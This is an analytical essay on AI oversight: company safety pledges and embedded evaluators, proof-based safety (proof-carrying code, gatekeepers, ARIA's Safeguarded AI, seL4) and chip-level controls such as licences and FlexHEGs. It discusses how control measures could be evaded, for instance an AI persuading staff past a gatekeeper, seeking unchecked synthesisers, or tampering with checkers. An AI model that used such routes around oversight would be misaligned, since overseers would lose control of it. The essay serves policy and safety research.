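Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic about slowing down. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need to do so together, and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company may well be careful without an agreement at a given time, but nobody outside Meta can rely on its caution, because Meta decides each time how long to wait.

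Two weeks later, on 29 September, Meta and five other companies (Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) joined President Trump in signing a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages the companies to establish internal controls and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it contains no penalties. CNBC quotes Trump praising the executives' "tremendous self-policing".

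### What the companies carried out

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (2026), the METR team had six members, who were given company hardware and a place to work and could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Akinai adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

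In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Both believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

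On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
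| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than it had proposed |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Four months and six weeks are much longer than six days, but neither is the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, asked listeners to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

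OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This answer is fair but incomplete. Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

The terms for publication are better than the terms for access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers can tell that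 something is missing, though not what.

Mowshowitz's view of the arrangement seems about right. He is glad that it exists and has credible partners, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but he is clear that it isn't what Altman promised. He also reports that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which were weaker than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

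Money could weaken the assessments too. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who pays the evaluators and how they will support themselves. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor with such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

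### A threshold and a pause

The most informative test of a voluntary policy so far began with a METR report on Anthropic. In a project that predated the September pledge, METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's summary of the result, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. METR's estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

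Other people can't easily check that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publishing the details would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR.

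He may be right, but that means evidence that a developer is moving dangerously fast can also help others catch up. Outsiders will therefore often have to trust the assessor instead of the data.

The speed mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In September the company had found no sustained doubling. When METR's report appeared on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

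Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may not have caused the change, because an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it declared that it had met its own threshold, on evidence it could have read either way. It probably would not have done so if the policy had no effect on its conduct.

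*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of the company's new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next flagship by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Eleven days before the announcement, the company had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, so it had to answer to new shareholders for the cost.

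A six-week delay is small compared with a doubling of speed. If Anthropic does advance at twice its former pace, then even if it stopped all research for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to. The actual loss is less, because smaller-scale research is continuing. Six weeks is also slightly shorter than the median lead at the frontier, so it is about as long as a leading company could pause without expecting to lose its place, though Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason.

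A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The limits would restrict some later system, whereas Anthropic had delayed its next one.

### Whether pledges turn into rules

On an optimistic reading, this untidy voluntary adoption is an early stage of rulemaking. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment with a practice, a best practice emerges, standards bodies write it down, and legislators turn the standard into law. Outside assessment has moved partway through this sequence. In 2023 it was an item in a survey. By early 2026 four leading companies had let METR try it, and by the end of September six had signed a document that called for it.

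The companies that signed the Accord have since agreed to deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review their compliance.

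Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. One of his proposed principles for federal law would require embedded assessors, which Anthropic had begun to host only six weeks earlier. Before legislators can copy a practice like this, someone has to show that it is workable, and companies that adopt it voluntarily are the obvious candidates.

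However, legislators who wait for best practice to emerge will tend to adopt whatever version the companies have settled on. If the version with approved interviewees and no access to Slack becomes normal, a law could do little more than make it compulsory.

On the pessimistic reading, companies keep their pledges only until doing so hurts their interests. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years and then became conditional on its lead. Altman's promise of employee-like access shrank within about two months. Missing the Accord's deadlines carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Companies that broke or diluted their promises mostly faced bad publicity. California is suing OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But the suit is over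 what OpenAI's systems did and the culture that allowed it, rather than over a broken pledge, and no court has yet tested the claims.

Both readings fit part of the record, and the difference is mostly explained by how much a company stood to lose. Companies have adopted methods that improved their products, published policies whose thresholds they could set themselves, and admitted assessors on terms they could negotiate. They have been much less reliable about commitments that could put them behind competitors. The main exception is Anthropic's short pause in November.

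A proven design would therefore have a good chance of voluntary adoption if it took little time and money to use, and the leading companies might well help turn it into a standard. If it delayed a company by several months, the record gives little reason to expect all of them to wait. Amodei, who has done more than his rivals to make voluntary restraint work, thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

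Even with perfect compliance, the Accord would cover only its signatories. No Chinese company has signed it, and neither has anyone who downloads and alters an open-weight model. If six American companies complied for a year, we would learn very little about what the next developer will do.

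## Machines that run only proved systems

A company that breaks its safety promises can still run whatever it has built. Some researchers want to prevent this by making computers that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. A developer that ignored a published safe design, whether from malice, carelessness or haste, would then have no machine to run its AGI on.

### Finding a proof and checking one

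The obvious way to make such a computer is to install an inspector program that decides whether any other program is safe, but no inspector can get every case right. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't.

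No inspection procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever erase the disk. For any program P that only does arithmetic, we can write a new program that runs P and then erases the disk. The new program erases the disk only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always predict erasure could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

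Rice's theorem only rules out a method that correctly judges every program, though people sometimes cite it as if it ruled out proofs of AI safety. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and a computer can refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof, although it would refuse some harmless programs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building proof checkers, allows the same kind of error. A checker may reject a correct proof, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

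So the developer has to find the proof, and the computer only has to check it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics. Its checker is 300 lines of code, short enough for people to read themselves, and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Since it doesn't matter who found the proof, even an AI that nobody trusts could supply one.

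### Proof-carrying code

George Necula, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how to attach proofs to ordinary software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). His method has five steps:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, which sets out what programs may do.
2. A standard tool goes through the developer's finished program, instruction by instruction, and produces a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
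3. The developer finds a proof of the formula and sends it along with the program.
4. The owner's computer works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof really proves that formula.
5. If it does, the computer runs the program.

Suppose the policy allows a program to read only the ten entries of a table, numbered 0 to 9. For an instruction that reads entry *i*, the tool produces the condition 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9. If the program always tests *i* before it reaches that instruction, the formula becomes "if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9", which is trivial to prove. If the programmer forgot the test, the formula is false when *i* is 12, so nobody can prove it.

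The fourth step deals with tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still holds for the altered program, that program also obeys the policy. A digital signature, by contrast, identifies who sent a program but gives no evidence of what it does.

Hibbard wanted designers to have to convince a regulator. Proof-carrying code also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it replaces the regulator's judgement with a mechanical check, so a designer can't pass by being persuasive. However, the policies in Necula's work mostly covered which memory a program could access, and were far more modest than a policy that keeps an AGI beneficial.

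### Extending the idea to AGI

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global industry standard requiring chips and operating systems that run only proof-carrying code. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then turn them into such code. People would write the specification with AI's help, but AI would never write the proof checker.

The plan would deal with open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. The original proof would not apply to an altered copy, so a complying chip would not run the copy. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug approval in the United States, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the requirement.

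Whoever could change the specification would therefore decide what every powerful computer may run. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building rules for changing the specification, such as a voting procedure, into secure hardware. These rules would make secret changes harder, but people would still have to agree on who votes.

They also expect that the AGI people finally run will generally not be a neural network, the kind of system behind today's leading models, because neural networks are too messy to prove much about. Researchers or other AIs would extract what a trained network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are strong at learning but other programs can run what was learned just as efficiently. If so, the alignment tax might be small once someone had done the conversion. But nobody has converted a large language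 model this way, and they concede that an AI might need to be an AGI already to write out its own knowledge as code.

Their claim that proof is the only route to guaranteed control is based on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful AGI may find it. This is right in principle, but a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states. So a system could well be safe even if no one can ever prove it, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attacker will find a flaw.

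### A model of the world

Unlike a policy about memory, a policy about harm needs a description of the world outside the computer, because whether an action hurts someone depends on what happens next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out what else a proof about harm requires. It combines three components.

| Component | What it is | For a self-driving car |
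|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world | How traffic, pedestrians, weather and the car's own parts behave |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | Ranked rules about driving lawfully and avoiding injury |
| Verifier | A tool that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A proved upper limit on the chance of breaking a rule |

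The guarantee can be a probability that allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million, that minimum is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. The actual probability may be higher, since a mistake in the model need not lead to harm, but the guarantee can still be worth little for an AGI that runs for years.

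The specification is probably the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from none to one that encodes everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write narrow ones, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute for harm may work well until a capable system starts optimising for it, as with Hibbard's smiling faces. A Friendly AI would need a specification near the top of the ranking, and nobody has written one.

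A separate verifier, often called a gatekeeper, can check each of an AI's outputs before anyone acts on it, so the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the AI itself. The AI can then be a neural network that nobody understands. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a version in which an AI agent attaches a short certificate to each action, which the recipient can check without repeating the agent's work or seeing its private data. This should lower the alignment tax a lot, because developers could keep their existing models. But the gatekeeper can only check what passes through it. If the specification covers orders to a factory but not conversations with the staff, the AI could still persuade an engineer to do something dangerous.

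### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to build tools for this through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

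ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy networks. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

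Nora Ammann, who took over as director, says in the revised thesis that another reason was the reduced chance of timely international consensus on gatekeepers. The programme, which set out to make proof a condition of deploying powerful AI, now works mainly on protecting other software from attack.

ARIA is paying eight teams a total of £22 million to produce proofs for real software and hardware, including code on Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. According to its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying something, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results. The first teams were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge what they have achieved.

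Outside the programme, AI has become much better at writing proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems completing proofs about cryptographic code already in production.

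These results support the claim that proofs are becoming less laborious. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone can specify what an AGI should do. The specification "return the original data" fits in a line, and everyone agrees on what it means.

### What the proof leaves out

Even a proof about ordinary software depends on things that nobody has proved. The system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* treats every AI agent as a possible cheat, but its designers still have to trust a proof checker, several compilers and translators, the code that reads files and prints verdicts, and the people who review the specifications. The designers also have to trust the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the chips. One such attack, Rowhammer, reads a row of memory so rapidly that bits in the neighbouring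 rows flip, and the machine no longer runs the correct program faithfully.

Many attacks don't need an error in the code. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from "pure cyber", a category that excludes deceiving staff and tampering with supplies. Perfectly verified software would still leave the other 60–70%, and an AGI might be very good at deceiving staff.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of August 2024, that the problem gets much worse in the physical world. A proof is about a symbolic model and cannot establish that the model matches reality. The effects people most want to rule out, such as what a new molecule does to a human body, are far too complicated to model in enough detail, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also thought that such proofs would lose the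 great advantage of proof-carrying code, which is that a computer can check the proof by itself. For a proof about a machine, someone has to inspect the machine, and inspect it again as parts wear out or people alter them.

Dalrymple and colleagues had replied to a similar objection a few months earlier. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They add that the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough for a good safety model.

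The last argument is clever, but a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only a model good enough to make one plan work. The AI might also have a good model of the world long before people had one they could check.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a better way to handle human behaviour. The model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of it. This makes the system more cautious. If the range includes everything people might do with an answer, the AI may not be able to say much.

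Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. But as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, today's theories are extremely accurate under familiar conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

Dickson's objection is strongest against broad promises, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that a biochemical design AI would produce only molecules provably safe for people. It is much weaker against narrow promises, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make the pathogens on a list. The synthesiser needs only the list and a way to compare sequences, not a model of the human body. The guarantee is useful, but it wouldn't cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to list.

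His point about inspection also holds for the checker itself, because someone could try to physically remove it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys. They would like a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. They also warn that attackers could easily put a chip out of action if it is designed to disable itself.

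### When a proved system rewrites itself

A design proved safe before self-improvement begins has to stay safe through every later rewrite. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Imagine an AI that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could work them all out, it wouldn't need a smarter successor. It knows only that each action will come with a proof from T. To approve the successor, it therefore needs a general principle:

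*if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.*

The AI cannot safely prove this principle from T. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. Let φ be "this action is safe". An AI that could prove the principle for every action could then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

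The AI can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if T can prove those axioms reliable. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways around this obstacle. Later researchers studied systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and can place some trust in their own future beliefs, but none of this work shows how to build a working AGI.

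A fixed checker outside the AI avoids part of the problem. The AI submits each new version with its own proof, and the checker tests that proof without approving another checker. People who trust T can conclude that every version is safe. The AI still can't prove from T that every version is safe, so the obstacle returns if the specification makes the first version responsible for everything its successors do. To avoid that, the specification would have to cover only each version's own actions and leave the successors to the checker.

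A proof about the first version of a published design is not enough if the AI can rewrite itself. Either the proof has to cover every possible rewrite, or each rewrite has to pass a checker that the AI cannot replace. Checking a proof is quick, so even a hard takeoff need not overwhelm the checker. But in that case people would have no time to revise a bad specification between versions.

### The precedent of seL4

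Anyone can already use a proved design for an important piece of software, a small kernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls memory and what each program can reach. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires. The team released the code and proofs free of charge in 2014.

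ARIA puts the work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. Linux, the kernel in most servers and Android phones, has about 40 million lines. Verifying it at the same rate would take more than 100,000 person-years, and that is probably an underestimate, since proof effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the software.

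The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors and showed that the kernel isolates programs from one another, but they don't cover information that leaks through timing.

Within those limits, seL4 has done very well. HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, used it alongside other verified components to protect vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break the flight-control software. Defence contractors use seL4 in devices that separate secret networks from public ones, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicle software on it.

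Yet most computers still run unverified kernels. The seL4 team had already done the 27 person-years of work and gave away the result, so the main obstacle must be the difficulty of switching. A small kernel lacks much of what Linux includes, such as most device drivers and file systems, so anyone who adopts it has to supply them. Changes to the kernel also require changes to the proof.

The larger obstacle is the software already in use. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann write in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that most techniques for building secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar collection of software already rests on insecure foundations, and rebuilding it from scratch is unattractive. They don't expect a disaster to change this. After a serious breach, they think, organisations will spend more on familiar methods that don't work, because those count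 as best practice and the better methods look experimental.

They suggest growing the secure system inside the old one, for example by running Linux on top of seL4, so that people can move over gradually. Cities prepare for earthquakes in a similar way when they require owners to strengthen buildings during other renovations. This might suit an AGI design too, if developers could add it to their existing systems piece by piece, though they may not have the decades that a city has.

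The precedent has limits. An unsafe AGI could kill the people who built it, while an unverified kernel rarely does its owner much harm, so developers should be more eager to adopt a proved design for AGI. AI may also reduce the work of switching, as it has with proofs. But seL4's history is decent evidence that a free, proved and well-tested design can remain a specialist product for more than a decade.

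### Machines without a checker

The adoption problem applies to the checkers as well, because manufacturers have to install them. Tegmark and Omohundro would require this by law. They write that a provable system guarantees compliance through physical impossibility rather than fear of the courts. That is true for a developer using a computer with a working checker, but the manufacturer's compliance would still depend on fear of the courts.

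This is still progress, since far fewer companies make advanced chips than write software. Building restrictions into those chips is a separate engineering problem. A new rule would not affect the millions of advanced chips people already own. A defector could buy old chips, or new ones from a country that never adopted the rule, and run a system with no proof.

Checkers could also go into the machines that a dangerous AI would want to use, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and the computers that control power grids. This would work without the defector's cooperation, because its AI would face a checker when it tried to use one of these machines. ARIA's turn towards protecting critical software is a step in this direction. This approach does require the owners of all that equipment to cooperate, since, as Ammann puts it, a proof is worth only as much as the "set of parties willing to act on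 it". An AI blocked by the checker in one laboratory's synthesiser could look for a synthesiser without one elsewhere.

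## Controls built into AI chips

*Imposing FAI* acknowledges that enforcement could work if AGI needed a scarce resource, because a single body could then supply it only to developers who build Friendly AI. Advanced chips are the most plausible such resource, with the advantage over rare materials that manufacturers can design them to report or block certain uses.

### Few makers and large sites

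The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for controlling chips in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, but advanced chips are expensive and very hard to make. One company, ASML, sells the machines that etch them. TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and only a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. A government that could regulate these companies could set rules for nearly every advanced chip before it was sold.

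Training a leading model also takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, more than 50,000 American homes use. Somebody has to supply that power, and satellites can photograph the buildings. A few dozen chips in an office are much easier to hide, and no chip control is likely to find them all.

Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, but an AI chip, unlike uranium, can be built to identify itself. The chip can hold a secret key, a number that it uses to sign messages and that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature, so a signed report is hard to forge as long as the key stays secret. Most phones already contain this kind of hardware, which lets them accept only approved operating systems and makes them useless to a thief.

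### Location checks and usage records

To check a chip's location, a trusted station sends it a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary networks add delays. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but it can't find a missing chip.

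In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect location checks to be precise only to the level of a country, unless the station checking the chip is close by. A stricter version would disable the chip unless it could confirm that it was in a permitted place. Both versions help against smuggling, but neither would expose a developer building an unsafe AGI in a permitted country.

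Usage records come closer to what a safe design needs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for checking that nobody uses large numbers of specialised chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules:

- The chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it arrived at the weights in a snapshot.
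- Authorities monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number outside the scheme.

The scheme does not affect consumer devices, and it keeps the developer's models and data confidential. But it depends on the developer proving that it did the training it claims to have done, and researchers have yet to perfect a method for this.

Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chips do more of the checking. Each chip issues a signed receipt for the operations it contributed to a result. Other chips add up the receipts and report a conclusion, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing the exact figure.

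Receipts can also rule out a secret training run. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. If the owner can account for all but 5 × 10^24 of those, the chips cannot have been used for a secret run of 10^25 operations in that time. Inspectors would have to total the unaccounted operations across all of a developer's data centres, because small gaps at several sites could together be large enough for such a run.

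### Expiring licences and limits on linking chips

Licences could stop a developer who breaks the rules, whereas records help people catch one. The chip would need a signed licence from some authority, either for large training runs or for any use at all, and would stop working when the licence ran out. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner controls which messages reach the chip, and so could block an order to stop, but can't forge a renewal.

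A shorter licence reduces the amount of computation chips can perform after an authority decides not to renew it. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 further operations under a three-month licence, compared with about 9 × 10^24 under a one-day licence. Aguirre suggests licensing an amount of computation instead of a period, and requiring signatures from several authorities so that no single one controls the chips.

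A limit on connections would restrict the size of a cluster. Hibbard's 2003 certificates for large clusters had the same purpose. Large models need thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so a manufacturer could give each chip a fixed list of other chips it may link to. The owner could then run many small jobs but not combine the chips for one very large job. The limit would be much less effective if developers learned to train equally good models over slow connections.

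Petrie and colleagues would also let a chip keep working without a licence if it can verify that it belongs to a small cluster with little connection to the outside. People with modest needs would then have less to fear from whoever issues the licences.

### Flexible guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could enforce many kinds of rules, while the proposals above each enforce only one. David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports on it.

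A FlexHEG is a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can keep records, encrypt results and block forbidden operations. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip. Updates could change the rules, and the device might stop working if its owner failed to install one every three months or so.

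A control built into an AI chip might refuse to continue training a model that scored above a limit on a test of dangerous abilities. It might also encrypt a finished model so that only approved chips could run it, with its safeguards in place. That would protect a safe design from people who download a model and strip its safeguards, provided the model never left the approved chips.

Owners could also irreversibly commit their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. That would give rivals in a race a stronger reason to trust each other to slow down than a public promise would.

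Dalrymple originally wanted the devices to enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without reporting anything to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many safety properties can't yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check them, and people would first have to trust that the device had essentially no flaws. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need some physical inspections and some sharing of information.

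### What manufacturers have built

Only the simpler parts of these proposals exist as products.

| Function | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed checks of a chip's identity and configuration | Available on Nvidia's two newest generations |
| Location checks | Available as software that data centres install |
| Verifiable records of training | Design, with some building blocks in existing chips |
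| Expiring licences for AI chips | Design, though other products have remote locks |
| Enforced limits on linking AI chips | Design |
| FlexHEG | Design |

The available functions come from Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. Its software sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia. Nvidia says the software is read-only, so it can't stop a chip. On the newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also has each chip sign measurements of its own configuration, and compares them with the values Nvidia expects. A chip that passes this check is genuine and has the right firmware, but the result doesn't show which AI its owner is running. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, doesn't support the check.

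The service uses these readings and the delay in communications to estimate where a chip is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

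Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a FlexHEG is feasible, but expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on licences and fixed groups of chips alongside them, since these could reduce risk sooner. A weaker FlexHEG might also come sooner. Besides redesigning chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to finished chips or changing only their firmware or software.

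### What a chip can show about a safe design

A count of operations can't show whether an AI is safe, because a Friendly AI and a disastrous one might each take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

Signed records of the program and data would be more useful, because they could help show whether a developer had followed the safe design. If the design is one particular program, an authority could sign it, and a chip could confirm that it is running that program. The safety claim would still depend entirely on the proof and its assumptions. If developers write their own programs to fit the design, the chip would also need to check a proof for each one, as machines that run only proved systems do.

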